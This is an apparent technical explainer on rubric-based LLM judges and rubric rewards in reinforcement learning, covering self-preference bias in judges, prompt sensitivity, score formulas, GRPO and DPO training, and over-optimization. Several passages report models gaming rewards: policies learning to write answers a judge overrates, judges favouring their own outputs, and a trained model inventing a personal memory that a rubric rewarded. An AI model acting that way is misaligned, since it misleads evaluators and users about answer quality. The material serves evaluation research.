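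Two of the three test sets had objective criteria. IFEval contains instructions that a program can check, such as a ban on commas. For LiveCodeBench, the judge read code and decided whether it would pass a particular test. For the third, HealthBench, the researchers used the majority verdict of five judges as the correct answer.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
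| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

The evidence from IFEval is weak. Only two of the twelve judges had a ratio clearly above 1, and GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 has a confidence interval from 0.48 to 2.53. On LiveCodeBench, most judges showed a clear bias, which extended to related models. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to pass a failure by another OpenAI model as one by an unrelated model. It was still an accurate judge overall, giving the correct verdict 97% of the time. It therefore rarely passed failures by unrelated models, and dividing by that low rate makes the ratio large.

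GPT-5's own bugs may be harder to spot than other models' bugs, but this explains only part of the effect. Pombal and colleagues grouped the solutions by how often all twelve judges had misjudged them, and GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups. Difficulty explains more for GPT-OSS-120B, whose ratio fell to 1.13 on the hardest solutions. A model that misreads a problem when writing the code may also misread it when judging the code. Recognition seems to matter too. The open models' ratio was 1.88 when they correctly identified a solution as their own and 0.72 when they did not.

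On HealthBench, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points more than the five-judge majority did, after the researchers corrected for its general strictness. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, gave itself nearly 11 points more. The bias was stronger for criteria about communication and emergency referrals than for criteria about accuracy. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.4 leads Claude Opus 4.7 by 1.1 points and is also the judge, so a bias as large as GPT-5's would exceed its lead.

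Taking the majority verdict of a panel of judges from five model families reduced GPT-5's self-preference ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20.15 to 4.18. The quality of the judges mattered more than the number of families. More reasoning did not reduce self-preference. It raised Claude Sonnet's accuracy on IFEval from 84% to 92%, but also raised its self-preference ratio from 0.98 to about 1.6. Self-preference was much worse when judges compared two answers directly, so it is not a reason to give up separate criteria.

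### Order, labels and wording

Changes to the prompt that should make no difference also affect scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, had judges score answers from 1 to 5, with a written description of each level. They then listed the descriptions from 5 down to 1, or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows the percentage of scores that changed on BiGGen Bench, a set of 2,780 answers with human scores.

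| Change to the prompt | GPT-4o | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Levels listed from 5 to 1 | 24% | 46% |
| Levels in random order | 23% | 35% |
| Letter grades | 18% | 31% |
| Roman numerals | 17% | 33% |

Changing the order of the levels doesn't necessarily make scores worse, and most scores that changed moved by only one level. When the levels ran from 5 to 1, the correlation with human scores rose slightly for both judges, from 0.57 to 0.58 for GPT-4o and from 0.51 to 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. Keeping the same order between tests therefore matters more than finding the ideal one, because if the order changes, a developer can't tell whether a higher score comes from a better model or from the different prompt.

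Reference answers had a larger effect. When Li and colleagues added one labelled 5, the top score, 46% of GPT-4o's scores changed and its agreement with people improved. References labelled 1 to 4 moved several judges' scores towards the reference's label, so a reference should be an answer that deserves full marks.

For yes/no criteria, the corresponding precaution is to vary the order of the possible verdicts. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders of the score options reduced the error for most models, but brought scores closer to human scores mainly for judges that were already strongly biased.

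The same prompt change can help one judge and hurt another. In addition to using separate calls, Huynh and colleagues gave the judges extra context and three example essays (one good, one average, one poor). On the argumentative essays, GPT-4o's agreement with people rose for all five traits, for example from 0.45 to 0.55 for word choice. Llama's agreement improved for none, and for word choice it fell from 0.55 to 0.51. For overall scores, the original prompt had 10 to 18 examples, and cutting these to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 0.44 to 0.39.

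Across their tests, examples and context tended to raise agreement, while complex criteria tended to lower it. They call a criterion complex if the judge has to weigh several things at once or resolve ambiguities between them. For example, "Explains the interaction clearly and gives appropriate advice" is complex because a reply can do one without the other. Simpler prompts did not always help, though, and because the edited prompts changed several things together, we can't tell from the results how much each change contributed.

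### Errors that judges share

If judges made independent mistakes, a panel would correct most of them. Rao and Callison-Burch tested this with 5,003 verdicts from seven benchmarks with human judgements. They used three inexpensive language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and two "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted verdict and write no text. The language models cost 16 to 357 times as much as the decision models, but each decision model was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

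The two kinds of judge mostly failed on the same answers, even though they work very differently. When one decision model, Jev, was confident and wrong, the language models gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if the errors had been independent. The researchers also simulated sending only uncertain verdicts to a language model. This saved money but beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points, even when they used the correct answers to choose the cut-off.

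On graded scales, the judges also agreed with each other more than with people. For essays by English learners, the average weighted kappa was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and human graders. On HelpSteer2, a set of rated assistant replies, a rule that gave every reply the same grades matched people 60.0% of the time, more often than any of the three language models did. Some of the disagreement with people may not be error, because the human graders had each benchmark's own instructions and the judges had new rubrics. People may have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' rubrics.

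Agreement among judges is a poor substitute for human labels. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with each other but not with people. A clearer criterion can lead every judge to misread it in the same way. Low agreement is more informative because it identifies criteria that need attention. When Pombal and colleagues removed the criteria on which judges disagreed most, self-preference fell.

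### Fixed rubrics and quoted evidence

RULERS, a method that Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, deals with several of these problems together. The researchers start from the observation that a judge interprets a rubric afresh for every answer, so its interpretation can drift. Their method has three stages:

1. A model turns the rubric into a checklist with rules about what counts as evidence. The developer then locks this version and uses it unchanged for every answer.
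2. The judge marks each item 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present) and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence satisfies the rules, for example that a quoted sentence really appears in the answer.
3. A statistical model, fitted to 200 answers with human scores, converts the marks to the human scale.

If four checklist items about an essay's organization get the marks 2, 1, 0 and 2, the essay earns 5 of 8 possible points, or 0.625. On a scale from 1 to 6, this becomes 1 + 0.625 × 5 = 4.125, which rounds to 4. In the last stage, the statistical model combines such trait scores into one number per essay. An essay at the 70th percentile by that number then gets the human score at the 70th percentile. This corrects for a judge that is generally too strict or rarely uses the top of the scale.

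The last stage gives RULERS an advantage over methods that don't use human scores, so the fairest comparison applies the same conversion to every method. The table shows this comparison for GPT-4o-mini, with agreement measured by weighted kappa.

| Texts | One direct score | Direct score, converted | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| School essays (ASAP 2.0) | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Essays by English learners (DREsS) | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
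| Summaries (SummHF) | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| Short texts written from data (WebNLG) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

RULERS clearly does better on essays. On summaries its lead is within the margin of error, and the converted direct score did better with only 100 human scores. When Hong and colleagues removed each stage in turn, agreement on school essays fell from 0.71 to between 0.66 and 0.68. The uncertainty of those figures is about 0.04 to 0.06, so the test does not establish what each stage contributes to performance on those essays.

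Apart from any effect on accuracy, the evidence check lets a person look up the quoted sentence. It catches invented evidence but not bad reasoning, because a genuine quotation may not support the verdict. It is also less useful for omissions, since a judge has nothing to quote when a reply never mentions the kidneys.

*Autorubric* combines a different set of remedies and doesn't need a large set of human scores. It makes separate calls, shuffles the possible verdicts, requires an explanation, and can add example answers or a panel of judges. The judge may also return "cannot assess", and the developer decides how that affects the score. In the ibuprofen example, the reply scored 0.67 with the kidney criterion failed. If the judge abstained on that criterion and the program skipped it, the reply would score 2.6/2.9, or 0.90. Skipping is fair when a criterion doesn't apply, but it can also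 raise a reply's score just because the judge was uncertain.

The paper tests these remedies on 80 chatbot conversations with three judges. Combined, they raised exact agreement with the reference labels by 3.1 points for Gemini 3 Flash, 2.7 for GPT-5.4-nano and 0.2 for Llama 3.1 8B. Shuffling appeared to help GPT and hurt Llama. The choice of judge made a much larger difference. Agreement was 60% for Gemini, 51% for GPT and 19% for Llama, and a panel of all three did worse than Gemini alone. The researchers ran each setup only once, and a model wrote both the conversations and their labels, so the small differences may be noise, but the gap between judges is too large to be. A developer should compare judges on some human verdicts before working on shuffling and panels.

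### From verdicts to points

The simplest formula for combining the verdicts is the weighted mean, as in the ibuprofen rubric. Its weights are 1.0 for each of the two essential criteria, 0.7 for the referral, 0.3 for the other painkiller and 0.9 for the pitfall, for a total of 3.9.

HealthBench expresses faults as negative points instead. Let P be the positive points an answer earns, N the points it loses for faults, and P_max the total of all positive points. *Autorubric* uses the same kind of rule, in this form:

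score = (P − N) / P_max, limited to the range from 0 to 1

The weighted mean of the ibuprofen rubric gives credit for each fault that the reply avoids. If N_max is the total penalty for all faults, that form is

score = (P + N_max − N) / (P_max + N_max)

Suppose a rubric has two good points worth +5 each and one fault worth −5. An empty answer has neither good point and avoids the fault, so it scores 0/10 = 0 under the points rule and 5/15 ≈ 0.33 under the form that credits avoided faults.

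Before the limit applies, the second formula for this rubric equals 1/3 plus 2/3 of the first. Both therefore rank the answers to one question in the same order, but the second puts their scores in a narrower range. The choice matters more when a developer averages over many questions, because the second formula gives more points just for avoiding faults when a question has many possible faults, which would benefit a model that often says very little.

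The points rule can also give a harmful answer the same score as an empty one. An answer that commits the fault and does nothing right gets −5/10, which the limit raises to 0. The form that credits avoided faults gives the harmful answer 0 and the empty one 0.33. A rubric that lists only faults needs another rule, because its P_max is zero. In that case *Autorubric* starts at 1 and subtracts penalties, so an empty answer gets full marks.

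Criteria with negative points can also confuse the judge. "Met" means that the answer has the fault, so a good answer should get "not met". The prompt that Pombal and colleagues used for HealthBench explains this with two examples. In one, a reply correctly says that smoking is bad for you, and the criterion is that it "fails to give the user accurate information". They found more self-preference on negative criteria than on positive ones.

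All these formulas depend on the weights. Huynh and colleagues avoided weights by using Pareto dominance, under which one essay beats another only if it scores at least as well on every trait and better on at least one. This conservative rule often leaves pairs of essays unranked, and rules like it tended to lower agreement with overall human scores. A developer can also skip the formula and have the judge weigh the criteria itself by giving an overall score informed by the rubric.

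### A veto for essential criteria

In a weighted sum, several minor successes can make up for a serious failure. The usual remedy is a veto, which sets the score to 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion. The table applies the formulas to four possible replies about ibuprofen.

| Reply | Weighted mean | Points rule | Weighted mean with veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out the pharmacist and the other painkiller | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
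| Leaves out only the kidneys | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Contains everything, but says to stop the lisinopril | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Empty | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

The first two replies both score 2.9/3.9 = 0.74, because 0.7 and 0.3 add up to the weight of one essential criterion, so only the veto separates them. The third reply shows that a veto on essential criteria alone isn't enough. It tells a patient to stop taking blood pressure medicine and still gets the highest score in every column. The rubric labels this advice a pitfall, so the veto doesn't apply. A developer who wants to rule out such replies has to add dangerous faults to the veto list.

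A veto also makes the judge's mistakes more damaging. In the weighted mean, wrongly failing an essential criterion lowers a reply's score by 1.0/3.9, or 0.26 points. With a veto, it lowers the score to zero. If a judge wrongly fails each essential criterion 5% of the time, and its errors are independent, a perfect reply scores zero about 10% of the time with two such criteria and 40% with ten. A judge that passes half of the criteria that a reply fails, like the invented one above, would also miss half of the cases that the veto is meant to catch.

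A veto list therefore works best when it is short and a stronger judge or a person checks its verdicts. A developer can also cap a vetoed reply's score at, say, 0.4 instead of setting it to 0. The reply that left out the kidneys would then score 0.4 and the empty one 0.23, so an almost complete answer would still rank above no answer.

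## Training a model on rubric scores

Once a judge has turned its verdicts into a score, a training algorithm can use the score to change the model that wrote the answer. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO rewards each answer for scoring above the others.

### One training step

Suppose a model has written four answers to one question, and a judge has graded them with the rubric. The scores are 0.74, 0.74, 0.50 and 0.26. GRPO then takes three steps:

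1. It subtracts the group's mean score, 0.56, which leaves 0.18, 0.18, −0.06 and −0.30.
2. It divides these differences by the standard deviation of the scores, 0.199. The results, called advantages, are about 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters to make the answers with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely.

As a formula, the advantage of answer i with reward r_i is

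A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. If the answer with 0.74 contains one bad sentence, GRPO makes that sentence more likely too. The model can only learn to avoid it over many groups, where answers without it tend to score higher.

Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, write out the full objective. Let ρ be a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. GRPO maximizes the average over all tokens of

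min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference model. The clip function keeps ρ within the stated limits, so the model gains nothing by changing a token's probability beyond them in a single update. Bansal and colleagues set the limits at 0.8 and 1.28. A token in a good answer that had a probability of 0.10 therefore brings no further benefit once its probability reaches 0.128.

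### Groups in which every answer scores the same

If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question. This happens often with rewards of 0 or 1. If each of G independent answers succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 0.1 probability of answering a hard question correctly, the probability that eight independent answers are all wrong is 0.43. Rubric scores can take more values than pass/fail scores, so they can separate a near miss from a complete failure.

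Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard tested this on a small model that rewrites users' questions for a search system. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. Their reward combined the rubric score with a graded measure of the search results. Scores differed within 44% of the groups, compared with 6.5% for a binary reward, though more than half of the groups still gave no signal. Search results improved by up to 6.7% on one measure. However, the comparison changed the retrieval measure as well as adding the rubric, so it doesn't show how much the rubric contributed.

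Near-ties cause a different problem. Suppose three replies about ibuprofen score 0.74, and a fourth scores 0.67 because the judge overlooked that it names another painkiller. The advantages are 0.58 for the first three and −1.73 for the fourth. They would be the same if the fourth reply had scored 0, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the gap. One wrong verdict on an optional criterion can therefore lower a reply's advantage as much as a dangerous answer would. A variant called Dr. GRPO leaves out the division.

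### Negative points in GRPO

Deducting points for faults and giving credit for avoiding them produce different scores but the same advantages. Let s be the score under the first rule, before any limit applies. With P_max and N_max again standing for the total positive points and total penalties, the score t under the second rule is

t = N_max / (P_max + N_max) + [P_max / (P_max + N_max)] · s

For a fixed rubric, this has the form t = a + b · s, where a and b are constants and b is positive. Subtracting the group mean removes a, and dividing by the standard deviation removes b.

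The table shows this for the rubric with two good points worth 5 each and one fault worth −5. The last two columns show what changes if the developer limits the first rule's scores to between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Points deducted | Avoided faults credited | Advantage under both | Points deducted, limited | Advantage after limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both good points | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.00 | 1.51 |
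| One good point | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| One good point and the fault | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.45 | 0.00 | −0.90 |
| Only the fault | −0.50 | 0.00 | −1.34 | 0.00 | −0.90 |

Once negative scores are raised to 0, GRPO no longer distinguishes between the last two answers. A developer who wants the model to learn from bad answers should therefore keep the negative scores during training, even if the published benchmark score has a floor of 0. The rule also matters in Dr. GRPO, where the second rule's advantages would be only two thirds as large.

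### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards*, from July 2025, compares several rewards on the same model. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions or about 20,000 science questions. GPT-4o wrote the medical rubrics and o3-mini the scientific ones, both from reference answers. The design called for 7 to 20 criteria per question, and the average was 7.5. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini graded them in one of five ways:

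- a plain score from 1 to 10
- a score from 1 to 10 after reading a reference answer
- separate verdicts on a generic rubric, the same for every question
- separate verdicts on a prompt-specific rubric, combined in a weighted sum
- one score from 1 to 10 after reading the prompt-specific rubric.

The last method did best overall. It improved on the plain score by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond's multiple-choice questions. These gains are relative, so a rise from 20 to 26 points is a 30% gain. The generic rubric did worse than the prompt-specific ones. Gunjal and colleagues attribute this to its lack of criteria for what each question requires.

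For a closer comparison, they trained on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others, which let them include the physicians' own rubrics. All three rubric methods in the table used a single overall score from a judge that had read the rubric.

| Training method | Score on 1,000 HealthBench questions |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers, without reinforcement learning | 20.4% |
| Plain score from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
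| Score from 1 to 10 with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Generated rubric, written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Generated rubric, written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

A reference answer added 7.8 points to the plain score, and a rubric written without one added 8.1. Together they added 12.0. The 0.3-point difference is far too small to support Gunjal and colleagues' claim that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" scoring with a reference answer. The table has no error bars. Another table in their paper gives 37.2% for what appears to be the same recipe that scored 35.9%, so repeated runs may differ by more than a point. That would also make the generated rubrics' lead over the physicians' rubrics uncertain.

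GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing, so a model could have learned to write answers that this judge overrates, which would raise its score without improving its advice. This is less of a concern for the multiple-choice test, because a program could check most of the answers, and the gain on that test was much smaller. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so benefits if other developers decide they need rubrics.

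The model that wrote the rubrics mattered less than the reference answers. Without references, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics by Qwen-7B, a much weaker model, led to 31.9%. Rubrics also made the choice of training judge less important. Policies trained with judges of different sizes scored between 0.250 and 0.279 when the judges used rubrics and between 0.220 and 0.254 when the judges scored without them, with the largest gain for the smallest judge.

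### Whether to train on separate verdicts

The single overall score has succeeded as a reward, which complicates the case for atomic criteria. Pan and colleagues found that judges are more accurate when they consider one criterion at a time, so we might expect the sum of separate verdicts to be the better reward.

Gunjal and colleagues suggest that fixed weights can be brittle, and their other results fit this explanation. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential, important or optional raised the HealthBench score from 37.2% to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%. The model seems to have benefited from a long list of criteria but not from the importance labels.

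An overall score can also reward clarity and other qualities that the rubric doesn't list. A developer who trains on overall scores can still grade a sample of answers criterion by criterion to see what the model has learned.

Some researchers keep the separate verdicts and replace the sum. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object that answers with different strengths can earn the same total, as the reply without the kidney warning did with the one that left out the pharmacist and the other painkiller. Their method borrows a model from educational testing, in which the probability that an answer of quality q meets criterion j is

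P(met) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a_j(q − b_j)))

Here b_j is the criterion's difficulty, and a_j is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates good answers from weak ones. A second model predicts both from the text of the question and the criterion. The reward comes from the estimate of the reply's quality that best fits all the verdicts together. If the kidney criterion's discrimination is greater than the other two combined, the reply that includes the kidney warning gets the higher reward.

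This is reasonable if all the criteria measure one underlying quality, but it fits safety criteria less well. An otherwise excellent reply may tell the patient to stop the lisinopril, so the criterion about that advice could have low discrimination even though it is the most important one on the list.

*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) describes a method that sorts criteria by the capability they test and puts more emphasis on capabilities in which the model is weak. On science questions, it raised scores by up to 7.43 points over the initial model and by up to 7.60 over reinforcement learning that ignores this structure. If both figures come from the same test, ordinary reinforcement learning left the model slightly worse than before training, so it would be a weak baseline.

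Ranasinghe, Pakin and O'Malley, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, give the judge access to source material that the policy never sees, so the judge can check an answer without relying on its own knowledge. They derived rubrics from a collection of about 100,000 scientific and technical documents and used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

### Instructions with many requirements

Some users give long instructions and want a model to follow all of them. For example, they may ask for five to eight hikes, sorted by length, with the time for each in a fixed format. *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 1,645 such prompts, many from long conversations. Experts wrote all the prompts and rubrics, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion.

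He and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, then used rubrics to train Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on other prompts. For this, they used expert data to train one version of Maverick to write rubrics and another to judge answers. Maverick's verdicts had an F1 score of 0.515 against human verdicts before this training. The score rose to 0.656 after training to imitate human graders, and to 0.728 after reinforcement learning that rewarded agreement with them. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723.

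| Benchmark | Maverick before | Maverick after |
|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF | 51.4% | 58.1% |
| MultiChallenge, conversations with several turns | 37.4% | 40.3% |
| IFEval | 89.9% | 90.0% |

This comparison is stronger than the one in *Rubrics as Rewards* in one respect, because the first two tests used a different judge (o3-mini) from the one used in training (the trained version of Maverick). But most of the gain was on He and colleagues' own benchmark, whose prompts resemble the training data. The data company Surge supplied the prompts and expert annotations. Surge, too, has an interest in demand for rubrics, but its customer reported the gain.

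The reward was also all-or-nothing, so an answer received 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. When the researchers instead used the share of criteria met as the reward, the final score on AdvancedIF was 53.6%. They report 55.7% for an equal mix of the two rewards, but the category scores they list for it average only 52.8%.

This seems to contradict the argument for graded rewards. A partial explanation is that ties are rare on questions that the model gets right about half the time, so a binary reward loses little there. With eight answers and a 50% chance of success, fewer than 1% of groups would be all successes or all failures. He and colleagues suggest that partial credit encourages a model to settle for meeting only some of the requirements, and that it adds noise from the judge's errors. The all-or-nothing reward also had the advantage of matching the benchmark, which gives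 no partial credit.

Counting only perfect answers can also make a gain look larger. In the small training run in *Autorubric*, the number of prompts with perfect scores rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, a much larger relative change than in the mean score. How convincing that rise is depends on how many prompts changed in each direction. Chance would be an unlikely explanation if nine prompts gained a perfect score and none lost one, but a plausible one if 15 gained one and six lost one.

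### Filtering answers and building preference pairs

GRPO needs a judge throughout training, because the model keeps writing new answers. Two simpler methods let the developer finish all the grading before training starts. Both could use the four answers that scored 0.74, 0.74, 0.50 and 0.26.

**Filtering** keeps only the answers that score above a threshold and trains the model to imitate them. With a threshold of 0.6, the model would imitate only the first two answers. Li and colleagues did this with answers by GPT-5.1 before they trained on RubricHub with reinforcement learning. Filtering is stable and easy to run, but it gives the model no examples of bad answers.

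The other method builds pairs of a better and a worse answer, such as the one that scored 0.74 and the one that scored 0.26. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one. DPO uses the rubric only to decide which answer is better, so a gap of 0.48 trains the model in the same way as a gap of 0.05. Developers usually discard pairs whose scores are too close. As the model improves, the stored answers become less typical of what it would write, whereas GRPO always grades the model's current answers.

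### Checklists and reward models

A reward model can also produce these pairs, so researchers can compare the two sources directly. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using instructions from real conversations between users and chatbots.

The researchers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to write checklists for 130,000 instructions. For each instruction, smaller models produced answers of varying quality, and Qwen listed the ways an answer could fail and gave each item a weight. Qwen then graded two answers from the model being trained, scoring each one from 0 to 100 on every item, and the researchers averaged 25 scores each time to reduce noise. When a program could check an item, such as whether a text contains a certain word, they included the program's result in the average.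 They kept the 40% of answer pairs with the largest difference on any single item.

The comparison includes other versions of the model, trained on pairs chosen by two reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, or by the 72B judge without a checklist. FollowBench and InFoBench test detailed instructions, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often the model answers people's everyday requests better than GPT-4 does. The IFEval column shows the share of prompts for which the model followed every instruction, under strict checking.

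| Who chose the better answer | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (original model) | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| Skywork | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| ArmoRM | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 36.2 |

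Only the checklist improved the model on all five tests, although the gain on this version of IFEval was just 0.1 points, or 2.3 with more lenient checking. The paper's title is still too strong, because Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, where it led by 4.4 points even after a correction for answer length. The checklist worked better for requests with explicit requirements, but a reward model could be better for ordinary conversation, where much of what people like is hard to list.

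The 72B judge is much larger than either reward model, so the fairest test of the checklist is to compare the same judge with and without it. The checklist added 5.0 points on FollowBench. It added 3.5 without the verification programs, so most of the benefit came from splitting the judgement into checklist items.

Viswanathan and colleagues found that reward models were better than checklists at predicting which of two answers people prefer. On difficult chat questions, the reward model Skywork was right 89.9% of the time and the checklist 80.7%. On safety questions the figures were 93.0% and 71.4%, and the researchers warn that their method does not replace safety training. The judge that best predicts preferences is therefore not always the best to train on. One possible reason is that DPO amplifies any superficial feature that a reward model scores highly, while a checklist ties the reward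 to the request.

The quality of the checklist mattered too. Training raised the FollowBench score by only 1.4 points when the 72B model wrote checklists from the instruction alone, compared with 3.9 points when it was also given possible answers. Grading took about four days on eight high-end processors. Averaging five scores instead of 25 cut that time by more than half and kept most of the benefit, except on the hardest constraints.

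The reward models in this comparison date from 2024, so newer ones may do better. The distinction has also become less clear, because some reward models, such as Rubric-RM, write a readable rubric before choosing an answer.

### Style and conversation

Requirements such as "mentions the kidneys" are easy to put in a rubric, but it is less obvious that a rubric can teach a model to write well. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and Zhejiang University tried this in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They collected more than 10,000 rubrics written by people and models, but trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on only about 5,000 examples. They filtered out questions on which the model already scored very high or very low, because it would learn little from them.

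Rubicon's developers found that training the model on strict instructions and creative writing at the same time often made it worse overall. They therefore trained it in two stages, first on instructions that programs and fixed rubrics could check, and then on creative and social tasks. Rubicon averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3 before this training and 68.1 for the much larger DeepSeek-V3.

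| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Creative Writing V3 | 77.8 | 81.9 |
| WritingBench | 75.7 | 80.1 |
| Judgemark V2 | 56.2 | 69.2 |
| EQ-Bench3 (emotional intelligence) | 73.4 | 79.6 |
| IFEval | 83.6 | 81.7 |
| Collie | 35.8 | 40.3 |
| IFScale | 54.7 | 60.8 |

The largest gain was on Judgemark, which tests how well a model judges writing. Excluding it lowers the average gain from 5.2 to 3.9 points. Performance on mathematics did not decline, and one competition score rose by 4.1 points. Huang and colleagues report that adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains, so having 10,000 rubrics is probably not the main reason for the improvement.

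One of their style rubrics shows how hard it is to define good writing with criteria. It specifies a "plain narrative" with short sentences, concrete details and restrained emotion, and the judge scores voice, ideas and language from 1 to 5. In the published example, a user asks when the model has felt most alive, and its answer begins with the moment "the alpine wind ceased its whisper". The language isn't plain, and the model invented the memory. The rubric rewards authenticity but has no criterion for whether the story is true.

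Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, used rubrics for similar tasks when it trained Kimi K2, an open model from 2025. K2 judged its own answers to each question by comparing them in pairs, using three kinds of rubric: general values for an assistant, rules against known tricks for raising the reward, and criteria that people had written for particular situations. K2 could choose how much weight to give most of these criteria, so the result was closer to an overall judgement informed by a rubric than to a sum of separate verdicts on each criterion.

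A model that grades itself could become more generous. Moonshot tried to prevent this by continually retraining the judge on tasks with verifiable answers, hoping that its accuracy would carry over to open questions. Comparing answers within a group also helps, because if the judge overrates all its own answers by the same amount, that amount cancels out when the algorithm subtracts the group mean. Some bias remains if the judge gives higher scores to the answers that sound most like its usual writing.

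K2 won 85.0% of its comparisons on a creative writing test, ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash with 72.8%. In July 2025 it ranked fifth overall and first among open models on a public leaderboard, based on more than 3,000 votes by users who did not know which model they were rating. These human votes are better evidence of quality than scores from the training judge. But they reflect everything that went into K2, including its size and its training on code and mathematics, so measuring the rubrics' contribution would require a version trained without them.

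## Changing the rubric as the model improves

A model gradually learns to satisfy the rubric it trains on, and then has less left to learn from it. The table shows this with invented verdicts on the ibuprofen question. Each cell covers four answers the model wrote to the same prompt.

| Criterion | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril | Yes, yes, no, no | Yes, yes, yes, yes |
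| The two drugs can harm the kidneys | Yes, no, no, no | Yes, yes, yes, yes |
| Ask a doctor or pharmacist | Yes, yes, yes, no | Yes, yes, yes, yes |
| Names another painkiller | No, yes, no, no | Yes, yes, yes, yes |
| Doesn't say to stop the lisinopril | Yes, yes, yes, yes | Yes, yes, yes, yes |
| **Score** | 0.92, 0.74, 0.41, 0.23 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| **Advantage in GRPO** | 1.27, 0.61, −0.61, −1.27 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

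Answers from late in training may still differ in quality. One may open with the kidney warning while another leaves it until the last line, but both get full marks, so the model learns nothing from the difference. Any remaining differences in score come only from the judge's mistakes.

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports this saturation in a model that wrote short stories. Its reward under a fixed rubric rose almost to the maximum, but its win rate against the original model did not consistently improve. A developer can respond by making the rubric more demanding before training, as RubricHub does, or by changing it during training.

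### Errors among the best answers

Over-optimization means that a model's reward keeps rising after the real quality of its answers has stopped improving or begun to fall. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2025) argues that this comes mainly from rewards that do not distinguish excellent answers from merely good ones.

If training reaches the known solution to the usual objective, each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β = 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 gets a factor of about 22,000, and an answer with a reward of 0.5 gets a factor of about 150. Training therefore amplifies the highest-scoring answers most, whether or not they deserve their scores.

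To make this exact, they measure an answer's true quality by its rank among the original model's answers, so that 0.9 means better than 90% of them. They assume that the reward's only fault is to put answers in the wrong order. If q(u) is the true quality of an answer with reward u, the average quality after training is

∫₀¹ q(u) e^(u/β) du / [β(e^(1/β) − 1)]

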